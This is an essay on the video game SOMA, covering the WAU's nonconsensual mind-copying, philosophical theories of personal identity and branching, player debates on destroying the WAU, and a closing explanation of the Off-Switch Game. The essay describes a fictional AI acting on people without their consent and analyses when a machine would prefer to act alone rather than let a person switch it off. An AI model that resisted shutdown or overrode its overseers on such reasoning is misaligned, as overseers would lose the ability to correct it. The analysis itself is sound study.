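If the WAU were learning, its results should have improved over time. The few dated results don't clearly show this, and one of the earliest was among the best. *A Beast Like Any Other*, another of the short stories, takes place just before the evacuation of Upsilon in April 2103. The technician Gavin Finley helps his colleague Louise Meuron switch on some emergency batteries. He forces open a locked door with his hands and disables a robot the size of a bear. When they get back to the crew's shelter, he sees another Gavin standing among his friends, and Carl Semken reaches into the first Gavin's stomach and pulls out a cord, revealing that he has been a robot all along.

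He was sane, mobile and useful a year before Simon-2. The timeline also suggests that his mind came from an incident in which the living Finley tried to steer a group of robots from a pilot seat and was then unconscious for thirty hours.

Some later results were much worse. One was the panicking mind in the DUNBAT, which the WAU took over in January 2104. In April, a user whose name included "WAU" accessed one of the deep-sea suits. A day later, the computer recorded the same suit under the name Jin Yoshida, a worker from Tau. By the time Simon meets him there, Yoshida is a monster whose body and suit the WAU has altered. If those entries record his transformation, it happened only four weeks before the WAU made Simon-2.

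Luck could produce a record like this. If each attempt had a 1% chance of working and the WAU made a hundred attempts, it would have about a 63% chance of at least one success. In another of the short stories, Peter Strasky reminds Catherine that she once compared blaming the WAU to blaming evolution for killer sharks. Evolution produces viable animals without planning them, and most of its variations fail. But it keeps the ones that succeed, and the WAU might do the same with Simon's design even if it found the design by chance.

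There is better evidence that the design itself is sound. At Omicron, Catherine imitates the WAU's process with a different corpse, a cortex chip, a battery pack and structure gel, and it works the first time. But she uses Simon's mind again, so her success doesn't show that anyone else would cope as well. Frictional had planned for Simon to meet another robot in a suit. In a design document that BrokenJadeMirror found in the game's files, this robot sits in a corner mumbling, convinced that he is human, partly because of problems with his simulated mind. The studio cut the scene, so he isn't part of the story, but the designers evidently didn't think a body like Simon's was enough to keep someone sane.

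### Does Simon stay sane because he doesn't notice?

At first Simon explains away everything strange about his body, which the poster in *SOMA and Personal Identity* counts as anosognosia. If his sanity depended on this mistake, the WAU's best result would be another deluded patient, different from the others only in being able to walk.

Munshi predicts something similar in the short stories, using Simon as his example. He imagines a copy discovering that he has lost his body and woken in the wrong time. If the copy "didn't go mad on the spot", Munshi says, he would have to accept that he was something completely new.

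Catherine tells Simon this at Lambda. He is shaken but carries on. Catherine also knows what she is, and she is generally calmer than him. Not noticing what he was may have helped Simon through his first hours, but he doesn't seem to need that afterwards.

The kind of body may matter more. Jakale, a commenter on Young's post about the submarine, pointed out that scans tend to go mad in robots that can't give them the sensations a human expects. Simon and Robin Bass's copy, which is in a diving suit, are among the sanest. If Jakale is right, the WAU has a discovery to build on. But Catherine doesn't fit this explanation, because she stays sane in a robot and then in a handheld tool. Ambigaming Corner claims that the minds the WAU put into human-robot hybrids "promptly went insane", but Simon is one of these hybrids and didn't.

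Simon also had help from Catherine. The WAU left him alone in a leaking power plant with no idea where he was, and she explained what had happened to him and gave him something to do. If the WAU made a hundred more Simons, they wouldn't each have someone like her to help them.

The game also follows Simon only briefly. Even counting both of his bodies, he has been awake for little more than two days at most when the ARK leaves, and he ends that time screaming at his only friend. A doctor wouldn't declare a new treatment safe after two days with one patient, even if that patient had done well.

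### The people it failed on

If the players are right that the WAU would eventually fill the Earth with healthy, sane people, the happiness of those people might far outweigh the pain of the failures. Someone who cares only about the total balance of happiness and pain could then accept Carl's agony as a step toward that outcome, much as medicine has learned from treatments that harmed early patients.

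A later success does not help Carl, however. People sometimes accept a painful operation because they expect to benefit from it themselves, but if each copy is a separate person, Carl suffers and somebody else gets the working body. Medical researchers face the same problem when a trial may help only future patients. They ask volunteers for consent, and they stop the trial if the treatment does too much harm.

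Of all the people the WAU used, Simon came closest to consenting. He had let Munshi keep the scan so that part of him could live on, but he can't have imagined waking up in a corpse on the seabed. Reed had even less say, since she died fighting the machine that took her body.

1minus1is0 most admired the WAU's habit of never shutting anyone down, but that habit makes its failures worse, because a copy in agony stays in agony. Killing such copies without asking would also be hard to defend. The WAU could perhaps have paused Carl instead, until it had something better to put him in, since Catherine's mind survives each move of her chip.

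Critics also disagree about what would count as success. Critical Video Game Studies' *horror as the machine* argues that the WAU's kind of preservation is undesirable because it saves too little of what made the crew human. That fits Carl and Amy well, but it is less convincing for Simon-2, who keeps his memories, his awkward jokes and his ability to care about other people. The objection would be much weaker if the WAU could reliably make more people like him and they were glad to be alive.

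But Simon has to decide before anyone knows whether the WAU can do that. His choice can't undo what Carl and Amy have been through, but it can affect how many more people the WAU brings to life, and in what condition. RossisBoss warned that it would go on to create "more Simons", along with others from its library of scans. The WAU's defenders expected the same thing and looked forward to it. They were picturing the Simon who can walk and talk, but judging by the WAU's record, the next copy seems at least as likely to end up like Carl.

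A reader of the Kotaku article asked, "Why not both?" Simon could launch the ARK and also leave the WAU running, since the copies in space would lose nothing if the WAU failed. The two projects therefore don't have to compete, but doing both wouldn't protect the people the WAU would keep experimenting on.

Kein first thought the decision didn't matter, because Simon was leaving on the ARK anyway and the WAU might as well fill the Earth with "weird robots", but then remembered that one Simon, and possibly two, would stay behind. With Catherine's chip burned out, the WAU is the only thing left that might repair them or give them someone to talk to.

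## The copying of Simon at Omicron and at the launch of the ARK

Catherine tells Simon more than once that a scan copies him without moving him. At Omicron he doesn't understand this until he hears his earlier self talking, and by the launch of the ARK he again hopes the scan will move him.

### Two Simons at Omicron

To enter the abyss, Simon needs a body in one of PATHOS-II's armoured diving suits, which can go down to 5,000 metres, according to the SOMA Wiki. The suit he finds at Omicron holds the headless body of Raleigh Herber, a dispatcher who was sitting in it when the black box overload killed her. Once Simon has equipped her body to run a scan, the last steps in Gamepressure's *Omicron station* are to match two sound waves on a terminal and sit in a chair in the same room.

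Static fills the screen and blurs to white. When the picture returns, the player is inside the suit, looking at a new pair of hands. Critical Video Game Studies' *Othering Through Continuity* describes how, in the next few seconds, Simon hears a distant voice, recognises it as his own and asks Catherine about it. The voice belongs to Simon-2, who is still in the chair in the old body.

Kotaku Australia transcribed part of the argument that follows. Catherine tells Simon-3 that she copied him, and that the man in Toronto lived on after his scan in the same way. Simon-3 insists there can't be two Simons. When she asks what he thought would happen, he says he expected her to put his mind in another body, "like a brain transplant", which would have left nobody in the chair.

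Simon-2 is unconscious by the time the player reaches him. The player can drain his battery from the terminal or leave him to wake up alone. Jenelle Salisbury, on the Blog of the APA, killed him so that he wouldn't wake in a dreadful place thinking the scan had gone wrong. Kotaku's writer also killed him, but admitted that this was easy to say as the Simon who survived. The person who decides for Simon-2 has his memories but won't have to live with the result. Simon-2 sat down expecting to leave with Catherine, and nobody asked him what he would want if he were left behind.

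### The launch at Phi

At Phi, Simon-3 sits in another pilot seat with the ARK loaded in the space gun. Salisbury noticed with some alarm that the same button starts both the upload and the launch. A twenty-second countdown begins, and a screen shows how much of the upload is left. The upload finishes in the last second, and Simon shouts that he has made it.

The screen goes to static and then white, as it did at Omicron. This time it clears to show the same launch dome without the ARK.

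Simon asks what went wrong. "Nothing!" Catherine says in Kotaku Australia's transcript. "They're out there, among the stars. We're here." Simon protests that he saw the upload finish. She tells him that he was copied but "didn't carry over", and that they both lost the coin toss, like the Simon at Omicron and the man who died in Toronto. He shouts that the copies on the ARK are "not us". Tampere University's essay calls this ironic, since Simon is a copy himself. Then Catherine's chip burns out, and he is begging her not to leave him alone when the credits begin.

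After the credits, Simon-4 wakes in a cave on the ARK and walks out into sunlight. He has human hands again, and if Simon lost an arm earlier because of the player's choices, that is restored too, according to the SOMA Wiki. The wiki describes him as completely unaware of the man he left behind. But he remembers seeing Simon-2 in the chair at Omicron, so he has enough information to work out that another Simon was left behind this time too.

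### Why copying feels like travelling

Catherine copies Simon at Phi just as she did at Omicron. The difference is what the player sees, as someone pointed out in the forum thread *Brain scan question* (2015).

| Place of the scan | Who stays | Who wakes as the copy | Where the player's view goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | Simon-1 | Simon-2, 89 years later | To the copy |
| Omicron | Simon-2 | Simon-3 | To the copy |
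| Phi | Simon-3 | Simon-4 | Stays with Simon-3, then moves to the copy after the credits |

In the first two scans, players sit down, the screen goes white, and they get up somewhere else, so they have good reason to expect the same from the third. At Phi they get up in the same place, which feels like losing a bet they had won twice. A player called Romulator replied in the thread that the view had to leave Simon-2 at Omicron for the story to continue.

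Thomas Grip planned to use this confusion. In PC Gamer's *SOMA interview*, he said that first-person games slightly blur the boundary between player and protagonist, and that Soma would "take full advantage" of it. Calixto explains that the blurring works so well because the player keeps controlling Simon, so even a jump of 89 years feels continuous. A film viewer, by contrast, can ask what the director meant by a sudden cut.

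Sawa goes further and treats the player and Simon as sharing an identity. Her article draws on posthumanism, a school of thought in which people are bound up with their machines and surroundings rather than self-contained. On her account, the player discovers who Simon is and also works out with him who "they" are, and this shared identity exists only while both take part.

This accurately describes the experience of playing, and it also helps explain the mistake. The player really does pass from Simon-1 to Simon-2 and then to Simon-3, but Simon has nobody outside him who can be moved this way. A commenter on Kotaku's article similarly said that each Simon stayed where he was while the game moved the player between them.

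Salisbury noticed this in her own disappointment. She had told herself before the launch that both Simons would be her, but she still badly wanted to be the one who reached the ARK. That wish made sense for her, because she was going to see through only one Simon's eyes. She thinks it would be irrational for Simon-3 to wish he had been the one on the ARK, because swapping the two would still leave one man in the sun and one on the seabed. He can still wish he weren't alone, which is mostly why he is screaming.

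### One man can't be two

Philosophers call a case in which one person seems to become two "fission" or "branching". It causes trouble for the ordinary idea that a person who survives something is the same individual afterwards. At Phi, the argument goes like this:

1. The man who sat down before the launch is the man who is still in the seat after it.
2. The man who sat down is also the man who wakes on the ARK.
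3. If one man is identical to each of two others, those two are identical to each other.
4. So the man in the seat is the man on the ARK.
5. But one of them is in the dark at the bottom of the sea while the other is in sunlight with Catherine, so they are two men.

"Identical" here means being one and the same individual. Twins who look exactly alike aren't identical in this sense, because there are two of them.

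The last two steps contradict each other, so we have to reject an earlier one. The easiest to reject is the claim that the man who sat down wakes on the ARK. But the reason to believe it is that Simon-4 has his memories and character, and there was no better reason to think Simon-2 was the man from Toronto. Anyone who rejects the claim therefore has to accept that the player controls the Simon from the opening scene for very little of the game. Calling the man left in the seat "Simon-3" both before and after the launch already assumes that his body determines who he is.

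### Four answers for Simon-3

The British philosopher Bernard Williams used branching to argue that having someone's memories isn't enough to make you that person. In *Personal Identity and Individuation* (1957), he imagined a man called Charles who wakes up with what seem to be all the memories of Guy Fawkes. Charles might seem to be Fawkes, but his brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they can't both be Fawkes. Since neither has a better claim, Williams thought neither would be him. He also thought Charles wouldn't be Fawkes even if Robert hadn't changed, because what happens to Robert shouldn't decide who Charles is. He concluded that being the same person requires having the same body.

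On this view, Simon-3 began at Omicron and is a new man with someone else's memories. He was never going to the ARK, so he hasn't missed it. He is also right that the copies are "not us", although he would have to add that he isn't the Simon from Toronto. The position is consistent, but it takes away the identity he has clung to since he woke up.

Derek Parfit, another British philosopher, thought people worried too much about identity. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he agreed that someone who divides into two can't be identical to both, but he argued that dividing isn't like dying. Each of the two people would remember the earlier life, share its plans and care about the same things. If only one of them existed, everyone would say the original person had survived, and adding the second can't make the outcome as bad as death. For Parfit, what matters is this psychological connection, which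 one person can have with two others even without being identical to both.

Parfit described a case very close to Simon's. A machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but the scanner damages his heart, and he will die within days. The replica promises to look after his family and finish his book. Parfit argued that dying while the replica lives on is about as good as ordinary survival, though he admitted that he would find this hard to believe.

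Parfit would tell Simon-3 that the launch gave the man who sat down for the scan most of what he had reason to want. Catherine takes this view when she insists that they succeeded. Simon-4 carries on the hopes Simon-3 had before the scan, but he will never know about the quarrel or the dark. The view is less comforting a minute later, because Simon-3 might have a long time alone in a suit that doesn't need food, whereas the dying man in Parfit's example loses only a few days, which his replica lives in his place. Parfit's argument makes Simon-3's death less bad, but doesn't improve the years he might spend alone before it.

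The American philosopher David Lewis tried to preserve the link between identity and what matters in survival. In *Survival and Identity* (1976), he treated a person as made up of stages over time, as a road is made up of stretches. Two roads can share a stretch, and a walker who crosses there crosses both. Similarly, on Lewis's view, if someone is going to divide, two people have been there all along, sharing stages until they separate.

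On Lewis's view, two men sat in the seat at Phi, sharing one body and one set of thoughts, and only one of them was ever going to the ARK. This removes the contradiction, because nobody turned into two people. But it also makes the number of people in a room depend on what happens later. If Catherine had cancelled the upload, there would have been only one man in the seat. On this view, Simon-3 really did share a life with the man on the ARK, but he had no future there to lose.

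In Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), whether a later person is you depends partly on who else exists. The later person is you if they continue you more closely than anyone else does, and closely enough. If two people tie, neither is you. There is no tie at Phi, because the man in the seat has the old body as well as the memories. On this account, Simon-3 is the man who sat down, and Simon-4 is somebody else.

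The theory gives a stranger result at Omicron. While Simon-2 is alive, he is his own closest continuer, but if the player drains his battery, Simon-3 is the closest one left. Killing Simon-2 might then make Simon-3 the same person as him. Williams would object that nothing has happened to Simon-3. The objection is strong, because it is odd for Simon-3's identity to depend on whether Simon-2's battery is drained.

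### Why there is no coin

Kotaku Australia explained the ending as a 50/50 chance of being the Simon who carries on or the Simon who stays. Many players understood it the same way, and Catherine encourages this reading by saying that she and Simon lost. Tampere University's essay suggests that she knows this reading is wrong and says so only to keep him going.

A scan has only one possible result, unlike a coin toss. Each time Catherine runs it, one person gets up from the chair and a copy exists somewhere else. Replying to GhylTarvoke (2017) in *The coin toss revisited*, a player called Abion47 compared the scan to a photocopier. The original stays on the glass, the copy comes out of the tray, and the machine never mixes them up.

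The crew's experience can't settle whether a scan works like a coin toss. The *Timeline of events in SOMA* dates thirty scans between 4 July and 2 September 2103, and in *SOMA Short Stories* the living Catherine says of her colleagues, "They all lose." The chance of losing thirty fair tosses in a row is about one in a billion, but the crew's losses don't count against the coin toss, because the person who gets up from the chair always feels like the loser, even if a soul has just flown to the ARK, and the copy always feels like the winner. Sawa quotes the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström making this point about teleportation. He says that asking the travellers whether they are still the same people doesn't help, because they will say yes whatever the truth is. The case against the coin toss is that nothing in the scanner could carry it out.

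The number is still useful in one case. Suppose Simon-3 and Simon-4 had both woken in identical dark rooms, each knowing that one room was on the ARK. Neither could tell from his memories which man he was. The American philosopher Adam Elga argued in *Defeating Dr. Evil with Self-Locating Belief* (2004) that people in this position should treat the possibilities as equally likely. Each Simon should then give himself a one-half chance of being on the ARK.

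This uncertainty is about where someone already is, and it exists only after the copying. Before the launch, Simon-3 could have known everything that was going to happen. (A follower of Lewis might say that the two men in the seat could already wonder which of them they were, but even then the outcome would not depend on chance.) In the game, the uncertainty lasts only until Simon opens his eyes and sees new hands at Omicron, or the launch dome at Phi.

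Also, the chance is one half only if there are exactly two people. If the doctors and students who shared Simon's 2015 scan had run it nine times in rooms that looked like Munshi's office, ten people would have remembered sitting down there, and each should have thought he had a one in ten chance of being the man about to walk out into Toronto.

### Mark Sarang and Continuity

Some of the crew thought they could change the result. Mark Sarang, an intelligence analyst at Theta, argued that a copy is the same self as the original at the moment of the scan, and that the two become different people only as they spend time apart. He concluded that if the original dies soon after the scan, the self has only one path left and wakes up on the ARK, an idea he called Continuity.

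Calixto describes Continuity as giving believers a 50/50 chance of waking on the ARK. In *SOMA Short Stories*, it is supposed to let them bypass the coin toss instead.

Catherine scanned Sarang on 12 July 2103, and he killed himself in the chair. The project stopped for seventeen days. The *Timeline of events in SOMA* lists six more people who killed themselves after their scans: Louise Meuron, Nathan Grau, Gavin Finley, Astrid Krier, Robin Bass and Guy Konrad. In total, seven of the thirty people Catherine had scanned killed themselves. After Bass died, the security officer John Strohmeier warned Catherine that one more death would end the project. Konrad died a week later, and the project stopped permanently.

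The short stories show how much the idea changed the mood at Theta. Catherine says that before Sarang, people laughed off the scan because nobody expected to go anywhere. Afterwards, they came in hoping they would. Peter Strasky cries when he finds himself still in the chair. Baxter Rogers asks whether he has drawn the short straw, then calls Catherine's salvation a lie, although she never promised it. The SOMA Wiki gives the dead a slightly different motive: to make the copy on the ARK the only true one, which someone could want without expecting to wake up there.

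Sarang's best argument, in a log that GhylTarvoke quotes, is that the body constantly replaces its cells and nobody thinks this ends a person's life, so it shouldn't matter that the ARK is made of something else. GhylTarvoke thought Sarang was wrong but found this hard to answer. A transporter would seem safe if it rebuilt someone from their own atoms and deadly if it used different ones, yet the atoms in a body are always changing.

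Abion47 replied that cells change gradually, while a scan makes a whole new mind at once. That difference is real, but a more important one is that a scan leaves the old person sitting in the chair, and replacing cells does not.

Continuity also requires a death in one place to change something in another. Nothing passes between the chair and the ARK once the scan is over, so Sarang's copy would have woken in the same way if Sarang had stayed alive, as Strasky's copy did while Strasky was alive. The period of grace puzzled Mudbill, another player in the thread. If the original can live for a few minutes and still "move", the copy must have a mind of its own during those minutes, and it is unclear what happens to that mind when the original arrives.

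Bass's case is a bigger problem for the theory. She died so that her self would have only one path to follow, but her copy in the robot at Theta gave it a second path that didn't lead to the ARK.

Of the four philosophers' theories, Nozick's supports Sarang the most, because it could allow the copy to become Sarang once the original was gone, but only if we ignore the short time when both existed. Parfit would say that Sarang already had everything that mattered on the ARK, so dying added nothing. Lewis would say that two men shared Sarang's past and one of them killed himself, while Williams would say that Sarang simply died.

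The deaths also harmed others. According to the timeline, seven of the crew were still waiting for a scan when the project stopped. They lost their places on the ARK because of a belief about how to reach it.

### What other people think about copies

Simon's confusion is easier to forgive given how much philosophers disagree about such cases. David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in the 2020 PhilPapers survey and published the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023). About 54% accepted or leaned towards the view that replacing someone's brain with a digital emulation would be death, and about 27% thought the person would survive. Opinion was more evenly split on a teleporter that rebuilds people from new matter, with 40% choosing death and 35% survival.

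Both questions are easier than Simon's, because in each case only one person is left at the end. A philosopher who thinks a person survives uploading when the upload replaces the brain could still deny that Simon-3 went to the ARK, since Simon-3 is still in his seat.

People without philosophical training may not share the assumption behind this problem, that one person cannot be in two places at once. Sara Weaver and John Turri's *Personal Identity and Persisting as Many* (2018) reports a series of experiments in which participants consistently judged one person to be in two places at the same time. If people ordinarily think this way, they would have no difficulty saying that Simon is both on the ARK and on the seabed.

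The contradiction remains, because the two Simons can still have different thoughts and die at different times. People may also mean different things by "the same person". Melissa Finlay and Christina Starmans argued in *Not the Same Same* (2022) that several studies of identity had really measured how similar someone was to their old self. Everyone can agree that Simon-3 and Simon-4 are very similar, but Simon wants to know whether he himself will be on the ARK.

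### Whether the ARK saves anyone

Before Sarang, the crew had a more modest idea of the ARK. In *SOMA Short Stories*, some compare it to sending a twin to paradise, or to the golden record that Voyager carried into space in 1977. On this view the ARK saves nobody at Theta, but it gives some new people a good life and leaves a trace of humanity. Both are worth doing whichever philosopher is right about identity.

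The new people would have a forest, a park and a city, and solar power that could in theory last for thousands of years. They couldn't steer the satellite or see out of it. Salisbury found this bleak, although she accepted that a simulated life might be no less real to the people living it.

Sawa is more suspicious. She cites the philosopher Stefan Lorenz Sorgner's warning that people who treat a utopia as a practical plan may sacrifice the present for a future that can't happen. She counts the ARK as such a plan because its supporters wanted literal immortality and most of them died. The warning fits Continuity very well, but it is less fair to Catherine, who told Strasky not to get his hopes up and wished that Bass wouldn't think of the scan as a coin toss.

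Sawa also argues that Simon's misery contradicts the promise that uploading would let a person carry on smoothly. But Simon felt so much like himself at Upsilon that he didn't notice he had changed bodies. His distress came from learning what and where he was, and it might have been much milder if he had first woken on the ARK.

On the path out of the cave, Simon-4 finds a terminal where he can answer a survey, which the SOMA Wiki reproduces. Its questions include whether his new existence feels like a direct continuation of his old self or something completely different, and whether it will be worth living. The last question is whether he would rather leave the project and accept death.

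## Johan Ross and the choice to destroy the WAU

Near the end of the game, Johan Ross asks Simon to destroy the WAU, which Ross had helped make hard to stop. Carthage had wanted the WAU throughout the station and had wanted Ross to work on it undisturbed. Before the comet, the engineer Heather Wolchezk turned off the external control systems for him. Ross doesn't explain in his log what those systems had controlled.

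Wolchezk also gave the WAU control of Upsilon's power plant, according to *SOMA Short Stories*. Until then, Baxter Rogers had decided how to channel heat from the rock below and had kept the automatic systems in check. After that, he did little besides maintenance.

These decisions probably looked sensible, since people have little reason to keep someone watching a machine that runs the heating and air well. But the WAU built its good record while the station could still call Lisbon for help, so that record was little evidence of what it would do after the comet.

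### Ross changes his mind

When gel began to burst through the pipes, Ross couldn't see how this benefited the WAU, but he assumed it was intentional. Later he wrote that the WAU's heart had filled so much of the core chamber that nobody could doubt its "heightened awareness". By September 2103 he wanted to leave. According to the *Timeline of events in SOMA*, he called the order to evacuate Tau "a gift" because it gave him an excuse to abandon the WAU.

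Julia Dahl assumed that Ross wanted to stay, so she exaggerated the danger after the evacuation failed. Her report frightened the staff at Omicron so much that its engineers stopped maintaining the radio relays in the abyss. She meant to protect Ross's research, but she cut him off from the people he needed to warn.

In the undated log "Termination", Ross accepted that the WAU was trying to save its creators, but he objected that nobody had told it what counted as saving them. "Where is the line drawn for what is human and what is not?" he asked, concluding that "we can't trust a machine to know". He wanted to end the project and thought he could do it with help from Omicron.

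People can't agree on where that line is either, so failing to find it isn't enough to justify destroying the WAU. Ross could have asked for a rule that made the WAU wait for a patient's consent. His better reason was that he could no longer change what it did. The SOMA Wiki describes how the core grew until it broke its support and fell to the floor, where the gel around it hardened into scales. The needles that had once altered its code may have been useless by then.

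Ross had a chance to leave when the ARK team reached Tau at Christmas. They had arranged for the Climber to collect them but decided to stay, so Ross and a colleague named Glasser set out to catch it instead. Ross was badly hurt on the way. He asked Glasser to tell Dahl that the WAU was out of control, and said that Sarang, who had been dead for five months, would know what to do. One of the WAU's creatures then killed Glasser.

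### The deaths at Omicron

Omicron's staff found Ross on the Climber a few days after Christmas. Dahl reported that he was dead, though the wiki calls him "half-dead". Lisa Cameron, Claudia Eames and Paula Lansky studied the body in containment, and the WAU began, in Dahl's words, "making a big buzz" about it. People had headaches, slept badly and bled from their noses and eyes. Dahl thought the WAU was trying to free Ross.

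On 15 January 2104, Cameron wrote that the WAU was definitely repairing Ross's corpse. It was consuming the glass tube that held him, and radiation seemed to be carrying instructions to the gel already inside his body.

Ross was also speaking telepathically to Raleigh Herber, the dispatcher, and told her about Alpha and his plan to kill the WAU with a special strain of structure gel. TV Tropes credits Herber with encoding the gel, while the timeline's compiler thinks Ross somehow got the Omicron crew to make it. On 16 January, Herber told Peter Strasky that she had something important to do and would be away for a couple of days.

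Carthage had counted on Dahl to deal with opposition to Ross's work. Dahl knew that Herber was going to look for Alpha, but said in a recording that she couldn't bring herself to stop her. Before Dahl finished the recording, a pulse overloaded her black box and her head exploded. The same pulse killed Herber in her diving suit, along with nearly everyone else at Omicron. Ross later tells Simon that Herber was going to take care of the WAU, "but the WAU shrieked".

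### Self-defence or accident

The WAU plausibly killed Herber in self-defence, because she was about to leave with the poison. Ross's account also supports this reading. But the WAU was still reviving Ross, who had put her up to it. *Johan Ross*, by the player Omertoso (2015), suggests that the WAU mistook Ross for one of its own creations because he was full of gel.

The deaths could also have been a side effect of the repairs. The staff's symptoms had lasted more than two weeks, and Cameron expected the ringing in people's heads to stop within hours, when Ross reached "100%". Strong electromagnetic fields could hurt the crew without anyone intending it. In the short stories, Rogers has heard that Catherine's scanner makes people's black boxes vibrate and gives them headaches.

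The timing could also be accidental. Ross may have been able to guide Herber only as he recovered, in which case her departure would have come close to the last stage of the repairs.

Commenters on Shamus's post about this part of the game proposed other motives for killing the staff. Steve Online thought the WAU did it because they were keeping Ross locked up. Felblood thought Ross did it to stop the WAU absorbing them, which seems unlikely because the deaths ruined his plan.

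An Omicron log from 2098 also records that Wolchezk enabled a black box update and that somebody implemented a Carthage "failsafe". The log doesn't describe what the failsafe did, so a player might wonder whether the company had built in a way to kill its own staff.

An accident seems slightly more likely, mainly because the alternative is that the WAU killed Herber over a plot but rescued the man behind it. An accident wouldn't excuse the WAU. The staff had been bleeding from their eyes for days, and a machine meant to keep people alive should have detected that its treatment of one dead man was hurting everyone around him.

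### The choice at Alpha

Simon picks up the poison without knowing what it is. In Gamepedia's walkthrough, the player takes a vial of gel from a cabinet at Omicron and puts it into Herber's body to prepare the suit for the abyss. By the time Ross explains at Alpha what the gel can do, Simon-3 has already carried it most of the way to the WAU in the suit and body of Herber, who was supposed to deliver it.

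The WAU's heart is now a massive growth in the middle of the chamber. Simon can push his arm into it, poisoning the WAU and losing a hand, or walk around it to the door. According to Fandom's walkthrough, he falls unconscious either way and wakes in the same room. A player who refused the first time can then change their mind.

If Simon refuses, Ross tries to force him and fails. If he agrees, Ross tries to kill him afterwards, because the gel in Simon's body is immune to the poison and the WAU might learn from it. A giant sea creature called the Leviathan kills Ross and then chases Simon to Phi. The chase and the ending are the same whichever choice the player makes.

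Some players didn't realise they had a choice. Gamepressure's *Alpha station* tells players to put a hand in the heart and doesn't mention that they can refuse. By contrast, the player Omertoso avoided doing anything unnecessary for fear that something might steal the ARK, and learned who Ross was only by reading the forum after finishing the game.

In the thread *What were the major choices in the game?* (himmatsj, 2015), a player called Larry complained that a decision with no consequences stops being important. He had expected the people he spared to turn up again. PBR replied that the choices were personal and that the ending was probably left unchanged on purpose.

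The poison may also need time to work, which is how MechaCrash, one of Shamus's commenters, explained why the monsters are still active after Simon delivers it. Simon launches the ARK soon afterwards, so the game may end before the WAU dies. A delay doesn't explain why the other characters barely mention what he has done. Their silence also bothered Eourist (2024) in *So what was the point of Johan Ross, site Alpha*, who had expected the decision to affect a later choice about whether to launch the ARK.

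### What players did, and why

Counting Shamus and Eourist, six people across the comments on Shamus's post and Eourist's thread say they killed the WAU, and one says they deliberately spared it. They aren't a random sample of players, because people choose whether to post and can see what others have written. Shamus also gave his own reasons for killing the WAU in the same post that asked readers for theirs. These numbers fit badly with Thomas Grip's impression, reported by Kotaku Australia, that many players sided with the WAU.

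Some players killed the WAU without much thought. Shamus killed it because it had made the monsters that kept chasing him. Echo Tango had spent so much time running from the monsters that the WAU's attempt to save people hadn't registered.

Ross warns that humanity will suffer forever if the WAU lives. This puzzled Shamus, since the last human, Sarah Lindwall, had just died. DGM reminded him of the people the WAU was keeping alive by force. Shamus then asked what would happen if somebody had already unplugged them all, hinting that he had.

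Sarachim, another commenter, argued that the WAU would keep creating new beings with human minds, none of whom had agreed to take part. Peter H. Coffin replied that nobody can ask a stored scan for its consent without running it first. That is true, but people can decide before being scanned. The crew did so when Catherine offered them a place on the ARK, but the WAU took its early scans without asking.

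Others were more worried about the sea. Daemian Lucifer killed the WAU because it was polluting marine life, which might otherwise recover and repopulate the surface. Kibble, a player in Eourist's thread, found the ending hopeful because life might recover and return the world to how it was before humans. But Felblood recalled that the station had detected no whales or squid just after the comet, and that their numbers grew rapidly once the WAU had spread. If the WAU had revived them, little of the natural ocean might be left to protect. Quent, who had killed the WAU, worried that it might have taken over every remaining ecosystem, in which case poisoning it would have killed everything.

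The players who wanted to spare the WAU thought about what would last. Firethorn, the one who deliberately let it live, expected the ARK to survive a couple of centuries at most and thought the WAU more likely to leave a lasting legacy. Firethorn also imagined the people on the ARK finding a way to repair the WAU by radio. Topazwolf preferred an alien world to a dead one, even if it eventually produced abominations that roamed the stars.

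Destroying the WAU could kill many of the people it keeps alive. In Eourist's thread, Slithersy expected all the WAU's creatures, including Simon, to die eventually. Ross would call that a mercy, but nobody has asked the sleepers at Theta whether they want to die, and Simon has his own plans.

Destroying the WAU also can't be undone, whereas a Simon who spares it could in principle come back later with the gel still in his body. That would be a good reason to wait if waiting did no harm. But Simon expects to leave on the ARK, and in the meantime the WAU can create more people like Carl. After Simon, there may be nobody left who can stop it. These risks make the case for destroying it somewhat stronger, unless Felblood is right about the ocean.

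The WAU doesn't try to stop Simon from reaching its heart. Felblood admired this and took it as a sign that the WAU, unlike Ross, was willing to let Simon choose. Felblood also thought the WAU had no drive to survive, and asked what idiot would program one into it.

### The off-switch game

Like the paper-clip machine, a machine with almost any task has a reason to stay on, even if nobody tells it to. A year after Soma came out, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worked out in *The Off-Switch Game* when a machine would have a reason to let a person stop it.

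Their model has one person and one robot. The robot wants to do whatever is best for the person, but isn't sure what that is. It has a plan in mind and three possible moves:

1. It can carry out the plan without giving the person a chance to stop it.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can tell the person about the plan and wait. The person then either allows it or switches the robot off.

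Suppose the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that its plan is worth +10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth -20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 - 0.4 × 20 = -2 on average. Switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a reliable person will allow the plan when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = +6.

Waiting is 6 points better than switching off because it keeps the expected benefit, and 8 points better than acting because it avoids the expected harm. If the robot couldn't wait, it would take the better of those two moves, so its gain from waiting is the smaller number, 6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that, with a reliable person, this gain is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks the plan might be good but might also be bad.

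A robot that is certain its plan is worth +10 gets +10 whether it acts alone or defers to a reliable person. If the person might make a mistake, the robot does better by acting alone. The table also includes a person who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time.

| What the robot believes | Act at once | Switch off | Wait for a reliable person | Wait for a person who is wrong 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
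| 60% chance of +10, 40% chance of -20 | -2 | 0 | +6 | +3.2 |
| 95% chance of +10, 5% chance of -20 | +8.5 | 0 | +9.5 | +7.4 |
| Certain of +10 | +10 | 0 | +10 | +8 |

The robot should wait even for the unreliable person in the first row, but ignore them in the other two. People would sometimes want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

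The robot must also believe that the person's decision is evidence about whether the plan is good. If it treats being switched off as random, waiting is never worth more than the better of its other two moves. If the person decided on the plan in the first row by tossing a coin, waiting would be worth -1.

### Whether the WAU was deferring to Simon

The WAU mostly behaves like the robot in the last row. It never tells anyone its plan and waits for an answer, even when the patient can talk, as Amy could. Ross thought a machine had to know what it means to be human before people could trust it. In the off-switch game, the machine only has to recognise that it might be wrong and that people know something it doesn't.

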